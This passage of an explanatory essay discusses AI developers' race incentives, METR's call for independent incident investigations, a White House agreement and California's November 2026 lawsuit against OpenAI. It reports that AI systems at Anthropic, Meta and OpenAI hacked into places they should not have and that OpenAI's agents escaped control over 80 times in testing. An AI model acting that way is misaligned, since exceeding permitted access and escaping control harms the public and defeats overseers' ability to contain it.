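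Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the most serious ones. Shared investigations could help rival developers agree about the risk, which they would need to do before a joint pause made sense to all of them.

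Major AI companies have since signed a non-binding agreement, organised by the White House, to develop AI responsibly. If the companies are now in an assurance game, it could help each believe that the others will be careful. If they are still in a prisoner's dilemma, each has good reason to sign it and race anyway.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of unfair competition, creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about the safety of its products. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from state investigators. OpenAI replied that the state was singling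 it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it would continue to cooperate.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the conduct and pay damages. If California wins, even a company that the attack did not frighten will profit less from racing carelessly, because it too could expect a lawsuit. That would reduce the gain from racing alone, even if companies still disagreed about the risk of disaster. It would have much less effect on a developer beyond the reach of American courts, and American companies that feared such a rival would still have a reason to race.
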